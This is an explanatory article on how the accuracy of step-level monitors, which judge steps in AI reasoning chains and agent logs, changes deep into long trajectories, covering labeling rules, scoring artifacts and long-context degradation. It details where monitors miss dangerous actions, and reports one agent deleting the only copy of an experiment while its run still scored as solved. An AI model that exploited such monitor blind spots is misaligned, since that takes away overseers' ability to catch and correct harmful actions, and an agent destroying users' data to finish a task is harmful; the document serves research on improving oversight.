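# How the accuracy of step-level monitors changes with depth in long AI trajectories

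## What a step-level monitor does and what depth means

A step-level monitor is a model or program that reads the record of another AI model's work and judges individual steps, for example whether a line of reasoning contains a mistake or whether a command is dangerous. Some monitors read chains of reasoning, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Others read the logs of agents, which are language models that act on a computer by calling tools (running commands, editing files, querying databases) and reading the results. Both kinds of record have grown long, which raises the question of whether a monitor judges the ninetieth step of a run as accurately as the ninth.

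A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run, including the task, the reasoning, the actions and the results that came back. A step is one unit of a trajectory, but researchers define that unit differently. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a thought, the action that follows it and the environment's response as one step. In *ProcessBench*, a test set of solutions to math problems, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat each paragraph as a step. They first had a language model redo the paragraph breaks, because some solutions had a break after every line and others had almost none. Step counts from different studies are therefore only loosely comparable. Tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write, are a steadier measure of length, since one step may contain twenty tokens, or tens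 of thousands if a command prints a large file.

The math solutions in Zheng and colleagues' work average between 5 and 9 steps. Rahman and colleagues' agent runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs, and 33 on TerminalBench, where they work at a command line. The longest runs reach 200 steps. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long agent runs, the median length ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps, depending on the source. *Classifier context rot*, a study of monitors for coding agents, reports that real transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of such monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

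Judging only the outcome would take much less work, but it can miss serious mistakes. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Right answers can also rest on bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered grade-school problems in their set, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection. Training on outcomes alone doesn't seem to fix this. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues rewarded models only for correct final answers. Even in the best case, 12.4% of the resulting correct solutions contained faulty reasoning, compared with 3.8% for their best method with feedback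 on the steps. Under the instructions for the step judge in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a right answer reached the wrong way counts as a failure.

A verdict on a finished run comes too late to stop a deletion made during it. *StepSafe* (2026) distinguishes judges of completed interactions from checks that must catch a risk before the action takes effect. *PrefixGuard* (2026) argues for warnings early enough that an operator can still intervene.

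### What monitors read and what they return

A whole-transcript monitor judges a trajectory after reading all of it. The monitor in *Classifier context rot* receives a list of harmful behaviors and the transcript, and must begin its reply with "true" or "false". This verdict covers the whole run, but it also tests step-level judgment when the run contains a single short dangerous action, because a "false" then means that the monitor missed that action. Other whole-transcript monitors also locate the errors. The auditor in Wang, Hou and colleagues' *HINTBench* (2026) labels the run safe or unsafe and lists the risky steps with a type for each, and Rahman and colleagues ask for the step number of the first mistake. All of these monitors can use later steps to judge earlier ones, for example when a deleted file turns out to be needed forty steps later, but they also have to find the deletion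 among everything that followed it.

A prefix monitor judges a step after seeing only the trajectory up to that step. In *PASTABench* (2026), the monitor gets the history so far at every round and answers "Continue" or "Interrupt". It does not see the user's original instructions, so it must infer the purpose from the tool calls. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) can judge either a completed trajectory or the history plus the agent's next proposed action.

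Prefix monitors are already in everyday use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) announced in August that this is now the default. By design, the classifier does not see tool results, as The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports. A monitor like this reads less than the full record, so its input is shorter than the agent's for the same session.

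Checking every prefix takes a lot of computation, as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out for guards that write out their verdicts. In a trajectory of 100 equally long steps, a monitor that rereads the whole prefix after each step reads 5,050 steps' worth of text instead of 100.

A process reward model (PRM) avoids most of that computation. It is trained to score each step of a chain of reasoning, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) predicts whether each step is correct after the step's last token, and one pass over the solution yields all the predictions. The PRM in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives an error probability at the end of every prefix. The underlying language model processes text strictly from left to right, so the score at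 step 9 cannot depend on step 10. Such a PRM is therefore a prefix monitor, even when someone runs it on a finished solution. To locate the first error, users take the first step whose probability of being correct falls below a threshold, usually 0.5 according to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025).

### Five quantities that get called depth

"Late in a long run" can mean at least five things: a high step index, many tokens before the step, many tokens after it, a large total length, or a high relative position (the step's index divided by the number of steps). In an invented example, an agent's run has 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, except that step 20 prints a huge test log and takes 101,000 tokens. The agent does something dangerous at step 30. The table shows how the five measures differ for that action across four altered versions of the run.

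| Version of the run | Step index | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total length | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 129,000 | 70,000 | 100 steps, 200,000 tokens | 0.30 |
| Log at step 20 cut to a normal step | 30 | 29,000 | 70,000 | 100 steps, 100,000 tokens | 0.30 |
| Run stops after step 40 | 30 | 129,000 | 10,000 | 40 steps, 140,000 tokens | 0.75 |
| 100 harmless steps added in front | 130 | 229,000 | 70,000 | 200 steps, 300,000 tokens | 0.65 |
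| 100 harmless steps added at the end | 30 | 129,000 | 170,000 | 200 steps, 300,000 tokens | 0.15 |

(The added steps take 1,000 tokens each. Harmless material of this kind, which a tester adds to lengthen a trajectory, is called padding.)

The action in the last row is the earliest by relative position, but a monitor that reads the whole transcript has 50% more text to read than in the original. Cutting the log removes 100,000 tokens of text before the action but doesn't change its step index or relative position. If a chart plots accuracy against only one of these columns, the trend it shows may be due to another.

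Which columns can matter depends on the monitor. When a prefix monitor judges step 30, the later text does not exist yet, so the monitor's input is the same in the original run, the run that stops at step 40 and the run with padding at the end. If a prefix monitor still scores worse at high relative positions, those steps must differ in some other way, perhaps in the kind of mistake that agents make near the end. All five columns can matter for a whole-transcript monitor, so *Classifier context rot* pads some transcripts only in front and others on both sides. Depth without a qualifier means how much of the trajectory precedes the step, in steps or in tokens.

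### Two rules for calling a step wrong

Measuring accuracy at depth requires labels for late steps, and two labeling rules in common use give opposite answers for many of them. Suppose a model works out a ten-step calculation:

1. 6 × 7 = 42
2. 42 + 8 = 50
3. 50 × 3 = 150
4. 150 − 35 = 125
5. 125 × 2 = 250
6. 250 + 50 = 300
7. 300 ÷ 20 = 15
8. 15 × 4 = 60
9. 60 + 12 = 72
10. 72 ÷ 2 = 36

Step 4 should give 115, and the right final answer is 34. Is step 9 wrong?

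Under local labels, an annotator judges each step alone, taking the earlier steps as given. Since 60 + 12 is 72, the step that adds them is correct, and only step 4 is wrong. Rahman and colleagues label agent runs similarly, judging each decision by what the agent knew at that point. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, also does not automatically mark unchanged steps as wrong just because they follow an error.

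Prefix labels mark every step from 4 to 10 as wrong, including step 9. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labeled the steps before it "correct" and the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". Jia and colleagues state the rule formally. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. Then y(t+1) ≥ y(t), because adding a step cannot remove an earlier error.

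So consider a monitor that checks each line's arithmetic perfectly and flags step 4 alone. By local labels it is flawless. By prefix labels it catches one wrong step out of seven, and all six misses come after the hit, which on a chart looks just like a monitor that fades with depth. A monitor that raises the alarm at step 4 and never lowers it has the opposite fortune: perfect by prefix labels, and by local labels guilty of false alarms on six of the nine good steps. Nothing about either monitor's eyesight has changed between the two scorings. (The share of wrong steps also changes with depth under prefix labels, which distorts some metrics further.)

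Some papers use compromise rules for labeling the steps after an error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. If the model had gone back at step 7 and redone the subtraction, the remaining steps would count as right under this rule and as wrong under strict prefix labels. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses the error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the faulty position. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because they consider correctness after that point ambiguous. That is defensible, but a benchmark built this way doesn't measure accuracy on steps after a mistake, and those may be most of the late steps in long runs.

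Even when the rule is settled, people disagree about how to apply it. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because no three expert annotators gave the same answer, even with as many as five annotators per solution.

### From basic metrics to a depth curve

Recall is the share of bad steps that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good steps that it flags. Both can also be calculated for whole runs, so it matters which unit a study counts. Neither figure means much without the other. Rahman and colleagues asked several models which of 600 software-engineering runs had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the 306 failures, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 31.7%. But the published precision figures (precision is the share of flagged runs that had really failed) imply that GPT-5.5 also flagged about 55% of the 294 correct runs, compared with about 17%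 for Opus. Much of the gap in recall therefore comes from GPT-5.5 flagging runs more readily.

Exact-step accuracy is stricter, since it is the share of failed runs in which the monitor names exactly the labeled step. Some studies allow a margin. Wang and colleagues accept any answer within three steps of the labeled one. Their runs average 24 steps, so this seven-step window covers 29% of a typical run, but it would cover less than 3% of a 257-step run. *LongRCA Bench* warns about this effect of fixed tolerances, which can make long runs look harder for a reason unrelated to the monitor.

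The depth curve puts recall and the false-positive rate together and follows both through the run. Fix one alarm threshold, group the steps by depth d, and compute

R(d) = the probability that the monitor flags a step, given that the step is wrong and lies at depth d

F(d) = the probability that the monitor flags a step, given that the step is right and lies at depth d

Suppose a monitor's recall falls from 90% in the first twenty steps to 60% in the last twenty. If its false-positive rate also falls, from 5% to 1%, the monitor may still separate good steps from bad about as well as before. In that case its scores have drifted, and a more sensitive threshold for late steps could recover much of the lost recall. If the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the monitor has become worse at separating good steps from bad, at least at that false-positive rate.

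The threshold has to stay fixed across depths because users normally choose one setting for everything. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) selects a single global threshold per model. Retuning the threshold at each depth would hide drift that would affect users. A fixed threshold can also trigger too early. *Agent Safety From Within* describes a case in which it would have triggered on the request made to the agent, before the agent had done any harm. The same evidence appears in runs where the agent later refuses.

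Few studies report how both recall and the false positive rate change with depth. *Classifier context rot* used prompts adjusted to keep the false positive rate below 2% on clean transcripts but did not measure that rate precisely, so its results are much more informative about recall.

### Three conjectures about a decline

If recall does fall with depth, there are three proposed causes. They are conjectures, and they can overlap.

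One possible cause is that late steps differ from the training data. A monitor trained mostly on early steps learns what mistakes look like there, and step 90 of an agent's run may resemble nothing it was trained on. The way PRMs are trained can create this mismatch, because Lightman and colleagues, among others, label steps only up to the first incorrect one. If this is the cause, more labels from late steps should help.

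The second conjecture concerns the scarcity of very long runs. A training set may cover every position but include too few runs that reach the latest positions to shape the monitor's behavior. A benchmark with only a handful of such runs also gives a noisy estimate of accuracy and may miss a real decline.

According to the third, earlier material and errors accumulate in the context, which is the text the monitor reads when it judges a step. The monitor then has more to search through, and more of it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A late step may look reasonable only because the monitor accepted a false premise much earlier in the run.

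Padding can test part of this because it adds text without adding errors. If recall still drops, inherited mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. But padding also moves the step to a position, and extends the run to a length, that may be rare in the monitor's training data, so either of the first two conjectures could explain the drop. Separating those two requires changing the training data while keeping the test runs the same.

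## Statistical artifacts that resemble a loss of accuracy

The way researchers score, label and collect runs can make a monitor's score fall with depth even when the monitor judges late steps as well as early ones. It can also keep the score level while the monitor gets worse. None of the three conjectures about a decline is worth testing until researchers have accounted for these effects.

### Guessing gets harder in longer runs

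Suppose a monitor has to name the one bad step in a failed run. A random guess is right 20% of the time in a 5-step run and 0.5% of the time in a 200-step run. A monitor that finds the step in 40% of runs, whatever their length, and guesses at random in the rest would score 52% on the 5-step runs (40%, plus a fifth of the remaining 60%) and 40.3% on the 200-step runs. Its accuracy drops by almost 12 points only because random guesses are right less often in longer runs.

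Accuracy corrected for guessing is (A − c)/(1 − c), where A is the accuracy and c the chance level, and it equals 40% in both cases. If it stays at 40%, a lower chance level can't bring this monitor's raw accuracy below 40%, so a drop from 52% to 20% would need another cause.

The average distance between the guessed step and the bad step is even more sensitive to length. If each is equally likely to be anywhere in a run of n steps, that average is (n² − 1)/(3n). This is 1.6 steps in a 5-step run and about 67 in a 200-step run, though both are about a third of the run's length.

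Who&When, a widely used test set, shows how large these effects can be. It contains failed runs by teams of language models, with a label on the step that caused each failure. Its 126 algorithm-generated runs have at most ten steps, while its 58 hand-crafted runs average 52 and reach 130. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of random guessing at 12.1% on the algorithm-generated runs and 5.1% on the hand-crafted ones. The second figure is higher than the 1.9% obtained by dividing one by the mean length of 52, because the chance level has to be averaged run by run and the shorter runs supply most of the lucky guesses. The paper's method, SOAP, scores steps by comparing a language model's internal representations of them with those from other failed runs. It identifies the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated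 runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. Correcting for guessing shrinks the 13-point gap to about 9 points, which is fewer than three runs in a test set of 29.

Fixed tolerance windows give short runs a further advantage. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of up to five steps on either side of the label. With the widest window, a rule that always names step 5 is counted as correct in every ten-step run.

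### Rules that never read the run

If the labels cluster at one position, always naming that position beats random guessing without reading the trajectory. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured how well such baselines do. Most of its agent data comes from τ-bench, where an agent with tools serves a simulated airline or retail customer. Success depends on the final state of the database, not on the conversation, so an agent can fail even if its last message is polite.

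On three of the paper's five sets of failed runs, the rule "always name the last step" was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. The paper's step finder, which picks the step where the agent's internal activations look least like those of successful runs, was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time on the same sets. GPT-4o, which read the whole run as a judge, was also less accurate than the rule on all three.

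Most of this comes from how the failures are labeled. To find the decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif replay each run against the database and look for the earliest change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. But most of these agents fail by giving up, without making such a change. In those cases, the researchers label the step where the agent gave up, either the hand-off to a human or the last tool call, which is by construction at or near the end of the run. In a larger collection of runs, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (36.4% of airline failures and 2.3% of retail failures). On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

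The chance level is as high as 42.5% because these runs are short. The average run length in each of the five sets is between 5 and 10 steps, and in the set where the rule scored 88%, 14 of the 34 failed runs have a single step, which is both first and last. The result is therefore good evidence of a labeling problem but poor evidence of how monitors perform on long trajectories. The share of failures with a confirmed step also varies a lot elsewhere: it was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks and 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The coding figure rises to 52.4% under a definition based only on whether the reference fix can still be applied, and not on whether the repaired code passes its tests.

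Labels like these can make accuracy appear to collapse as runs get longer. On one airline set, the GPT-4o judge named the labeled step in all 7 runs of at most five steps, but in only 6 of the 32 longer ones. In 18 of those 32, it chose one of the first two steps. It seems to have looked for the root cause, while the label marked the point of giving up, and the two nearly coincide in a short run. Naagarajan and Streif then told a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B, which convention the labels follow. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one airline set and from 5% to 31% on the other, which means that much of its error had come from using a different convention.

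### Positional lift and the methods that keep an advantage

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best positional rule. For a run with steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, they consider three rules: name step 0, name the middle step (n − 1)/2 after rounding, or name step n − 1. They pick the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, then average over 2,000 such splits. Picking and scoring the winner on the same runs would flatter it. The positional lift is then

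L = (accuracy of the method) − (accuracy of the best positional rule).

They add an interval from resampling the runs, a permutation test and a correction for the number of comparisons. Their own step finder scored 31% on the airline set, where the rule scored 67%, so its lift L is 31 − 67 = −36 points. A negative lift does not prove that a method ignores the content. Where the rule is right 96% of the time, a perfect method can gain only 4 points.

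Six of the 30 pairings of method and test set they ran showed a lift that survived the correction. All six paired a language-model judge with ProcessBench, the math set, where positional rules do little better than chance. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52.0% of faulty grade-school solutions, while the best positional rule found it in 19.3%. No method they ran on agent trajectories showed a lift that survived the correction.

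Their audit of TRAIL is a useful check because TRAIL's 143 real agent traces average about 32 steps and the labels are not concentrated at the end. The best positional rule is right only 10% of the time on the information-retrieval traces and 3% on the software traces. The GPT-4o judge did even worse. It never picked the exact labeled step, though it came within two steps in 18% of traces. That looks like a real weakness on long traces, but the labels may account for part of it. Annotators marked more than one error in 81.1% of the traces (about four on average), and the scoring accepts only one of them. Annotators also disagreed over which step to blame, which adds noise.

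Several published systems do better. Naagarajan and Streif could not rerun the specialist models because their weights are unreleased, so they applied the correction to published accuracies on Who&When. RAFFLES alternates between a judge that proposes a step and an evaluator that checks the proposal. AgenTracer is a model trained for this task, CORRECT retrieves descriptions of known kinds of error, and CHIEF builds a graph of causes. The table gives each system's accuracy and its lift in points.

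| Method | Algorithm-generated runs (always first: 15.9%) | Hand-crafted runs (always last: 12.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, +35.7 | 27.6%, +15.5 |
| AgenTracer, given the task's answer | 42.9%, +27.0 | – |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | 37.3%, +21.4 | – |
| AgenTracer, setting not stated | – | 20.7%, +8.6 (could be zero) |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, +22.2 | 17.2%, +5.1 (could be zero) |
| CHIEF | – | 29.3%, +17.2 |
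| Best result in the original Who&When study | 25.4%, +9.5 (could be zero) | 8.6%, −3.4 |

Six of the ten results are still clearly better than the three rules. This is a fairly weak test, however, because better rules exist. Always naming the second step, regardless of what the run contains, is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs. That is higher than the original study's best result but lower than the results of RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT.

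A larger worry is that the published accuracies may not be reproducible. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran two of the methods with GPT-4o, CHIEF scored 14.9% on the hand-crafted runs and CORRECT scored 15.3% on the algorithm-generated ones, close to the positional rules' scores. These reruns do not refute the original results, because they used only half of each set for testing and CORRECT reached 29.1% with another underlying model, but they make the advantage of these two methods less certain. The audit did not include SOAP, whose accuracies of 47.6% and 34.5% are well above those of every positional rule that Naagarajan and Streif tried.

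Some methods deliberately favor early steps. Zhu and colleagues add a term to each step's score that falls linearly from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last. Their reason is that the late consequences of a mistake are often more conspicuous than the mistake itself. Removing the term lowers accuracy from 29.6% to 27.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the hand-crafted ones. Using this regularity in the data is reasonable, but a method designed to prefer early steps will tend to look worse on late errors.

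### A changing share of bad steps

Plain accuracy, the share of all steps that a monitor judges correctly, depends on how many of those steps are bad. For example, a monitor might be right on 95% of good steps and 50% of bad ones at every depth. If 5% of early steps are bad, its accuracy on early steps is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50% = 92.75%. If 40% of late steps are bad, its accuracy on late steps is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 77%. Accuracy falls by almost 16 points even though the monitor is just as good at judging each type of step. Prefix labels automatically produce this kind of shift in the share of bad steps.

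Precision, counted here over steps, instead rises from 34% to 87% for the same monitor, so a chart of precision would suggest that the monitor improves with depth.

A change in the mix of good and bad steps can also hide a real loss. For example, recall on bad steps could halve from 80% to 40% while bad steps fall from 10% of early steps to 2% of late ones. If the monitor still judges 95% of good steps correctly, its overall accuracy barely changes, from 93.5% to 93.9%, even though it now misses most bad steps.

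Verdicts on whole runs have the same problem. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-Small-24B to score 660 runs, of which 596 had failed. It labeled 640 of them failures, including all 64 successes, yet its accuracy was 87% because most of the runs had failed.

The share of failed runs often changes with length, so length alone can help predict failure. A common measure of this predictive power is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failed run above a random successful one (0.5 is chance). On these 660 runs, transcript length had an AUROC of 0.640 and the number of steps 0.716. The best monitor, which used the agent's internal activations, reached 0.787, but this fell to 0.679 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of its score that length could predict. A monitor that partly tracks length will flag a larger share of long runs, whether or not they failed, so its recall can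 seem to improve with length. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks (0.740) but slightly shorter on retail tasks (0.456).

### Long runs come from different tasks

Separate curves for good and bad steps remove the effect of the class mix, but long runs may still come from harder tasks or other domains. Suppose a monitor's recall rises from 88% on early steps to 92% on late ones in easy tasks, and from 58% to 62% in hard tasks. If easy tasks supply 80% of the early bad steps but only 20% of the late ones, overall recall still falls from 82% to 68%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

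Jia and Mu (2026) encountered this artifact in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took a chain of reasoning that led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The experiment measures whether the model follows the error, not whether a monitor notices it, but the same artifact applies to both. The final answer was wrong in 33.5% of cases when the corrupted step was a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters.

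That steady trend may not come from position itself, because an error at a late step also has fewer remaining steps in which to do damage. Jia and Mu therefore looked separately at cases with three or four steps remaining. The rates in those cases were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with the late position now the worst. The task mix accounts for most of this. Among the late cases, the error rate was 38.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

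Holding the number of remaining steps fixed made the chains in the late group longer. With three or four steps left, a step three quarters of the way through belongs to a chain of roughly 12 to 16 steps, while a step a quarter of the way through belongs to a chain of 4 or 5. This casts doubt on Jia and Mu's explanation, which attributes the pattern to short chains that they say are typical of the harder tasks. The size of the reversal is also uncertain, because two human annotators rejected 40% of a sample of 35 error labels on BIG-Bench Hard. Still, the error rate differs by 37 points between the easiest and hardest of the three test sets, and by only 11 between early and late positions, so even a modest change in the task mix along the curve can outweigh an effect of depth.

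### Answer text at the end of a chain

An apparent effect of depth can also come from what the steps contain. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so the last part of the chain differs from the rest in content as well as depth. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small language models complete GSM8K solutions with errors planted in the first, middle or final third, and asked for the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 97% with intact solutions, 98% with errors in the first third, 97% with errors in the middle third and 21% with errors in the final third.

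When Garcia removed only the answer line and kept the reasoning, errors in the final third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, so those four numbers are weak evidence that the model depends on late reasoning and ignores the rest. The pattern reversed for another model, Phi-3-mini, on a separate set of synthetic problems whose solutions never restate the answer. Errors in the first third cut its accuracy from 80% to 3%, while errors in the final third cut it only to 70%.

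Position still mattered for the answer line itself. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it followed correct reasoning, but in 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. The effect also fades in larger models. Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong final line in 1% of cases, so the 19-fold figure should not be assumed to apply to today's strongest models.

Garcia tested models that use a chain to answer a question, not monitors, but a test of monitors can contain the same confound. If the error planted near the end is a wrong final answer, a monitor can catch it by solving the problem itself and comparing results, without checking any of the late steps. Its recall would then rise at the end of the chain, which could hide a decline in how well it reads the reasoning just before.

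## How language models lose information in long inputs

Careful scoring removes the artifacts, but a monitor may still judge late steps less accurately. Most monitors are language models, which often use a fact less reliably when more text surrounds it. This happens even when the input is much shorter than the context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. A model with a one-million-token window can process a 500,000-token transcript in one pass, but a dangerous command in the middle may not affect its verdict.

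### Attention, position and look-alikes

Language models combine information through a mechanism called attention. To process a token, the model compares it with the tokens before it, gives each of those a relevance score s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

The sum in the denominator covers all the tokens, so each added token takes some of the weight even if it is irrelevant. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others. It gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens, but only 4% among 500,000. To keep 69% among 500,000, it would need a lead of 13.9 points. A model can learn to produce larger leads, and it computes many sets of weights in parallel, so this calculation shows why longer inputs make it harder to keep weight on the relevant token, but not how much information a particular model will lose.

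*MSA* (2026) attributes the decline in GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek-V3.2's question-answering scores on longer texts to this kind of dilution. The paper's architecture attends to only part of the stored text, and its score fell by only 8.8% as the text grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. But the architecture also encodes positions differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

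Attention alone ignores word order, so models also encode each token's position. In the common rotary scheme, the model rotates pairs of numbers in a token's representation by an angle that grows with its position, so the relevance score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The pairs rotate at different speeds. A pair that turns once every 60,000 tokens completes only about half a turn in a model trained on inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. At a distance of 50,000 tokens it reaches 300 degrees, which did not occur in training. Developers therefore stretch the encoding by slowing such pairs down. A fourfold stretch reduces the angle at that distance to 75 degrees, which did occur in training, but it also brings the angles for different distances closer together.

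Long inputs may have been rare in a model's training data, even at lengths its context window officially covers. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proposes that models adapt mainly to short and medium inputs. It reports that F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrong answers, fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 beyond a certain length, even though all the text was relevant. The paper infers its explanation about training from this measured drop.

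The other proposed cause is distractors, which are passages that resemble the target. In an agent's log, twenty harmless deletions of temporary folders might surround the one deletion that mattered. A distractor with the same relevance score as the target gets the same weight at any input length, but a longer input has room for more distractors.

### From matching words to connecting facts

Early tests of long inputs required models to do little more than search. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt released in 2023, the tester hides a sentence in unrelated essays and asks the model about it. The question typically shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model can find the answer by matching words.

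In the 2023 paper that gave us the phrase "lost in the middle", Liu and colleagues found that models retrieve information much less accurately from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), this pattern has appeared in models with context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A whole-transcript monitor with this weakness would be least accurate on step 50 of 100 and recover by step 95, so a plot of its accuracy against depth would be U-shaped.

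RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) added tasks that link several planted facts, such as following a value through a chain of variables. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) point out that each fact in RULER leads unambiguously to the next, so the model never has to search among alternatives. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced RULER's aggregation tasks because leading models already scored nearly perfectly on them.

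NoLiMa (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, removes the words shared between the question and the hidden sentence that answers it. For example, one hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, a model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) recounts that scores fall significantly on such questions. However, 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-sentence pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures both knowledge and reading.

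### Chroma's experiments with a constant task

Longer inputs often pose harder problems too, so it is difficult to tell whether length or difficulty causes a drop in accuracy. In July 2025, Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, tried to separate the two by keeping simple tasks constant and varying only the input length. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several from the Qwen3 family. In the main experiments, the researchers hid a sentence at 11 positions in inputs of 8 lengths, using either essays or research papers as filler. For each question, they wrote eight sentences to hide, some closer to the question in meaning than others.

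In every experiment, performance fell as inputs got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence the models had to find only loosely matched the question. The stronger models found such sentences in short inputs, so the loose match alone was not too hard for them. The sentence's position in the input made no notable difference in this task, unlike in Liu and colleagues' work.

In the distractor experiment, models were asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The distractors included the best advice from a professor and the worst advice from a classmate. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A monitor that reports finding nothing could let a bad step pass, and one that gives a confident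 wrong answer could blame the wrong step.

All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences than when it left them in a logical order. Chroma has no explanation for this. Agent transcripts follow a logical order, so a test that pads them with disconnected text may underestimate how much accuracy models lose on long inputs.

Two further experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of length alone. On 306 questions about long chat histories, every model did better with a relevant excerpt of about 300 tokens than with the full history of about 113,000, but models given the excerpt also didn't have to search for the relevant text. In the other experiment, models had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repetitions, so the output grew along with the input. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that short, well-chosen inputs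 work better, though it released its code so that others could repeat the tests.

### Losses from length alone

Chroma's filler takes up attention, increases the distance between relevant parts of the input, and may contain accidental near-matches, all at once. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated some of these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems, with the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

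With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
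|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Grade-school math | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

In the masked runs, the models attended to the same text as in the short version, and only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Diluted attention and distractors therefore can't explain the drop in performance. This suggests that the position encoding is responsible, and Du and colleagues link the drop to a bias toward positions common in training. Confirming that would require retraining a model on a different mix of distances.

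Something other than distance also lowers accuracy. When the researchers put the spaces before the facts, which kept the facts next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. One possible reason is that the models attended to the spaces.

These experiments show that added length lowers accuracy even without distractors, and Chroma's show that distractors lower it further. The role of position encodings is a fairly strong inference, because masking leaves few other explanations. The case for diluted attention is weaker because, although the arithmetic is sound, neither study shows that a smaller weight on the needed fact caused a wrong answer.

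The losses in the table are not a reliable estimate for stronger models. Llama and Mistral are small, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. With 30,000 spaces between facts and question, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly but lost 7 points on math, 3.1 on code and 1 on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on math.

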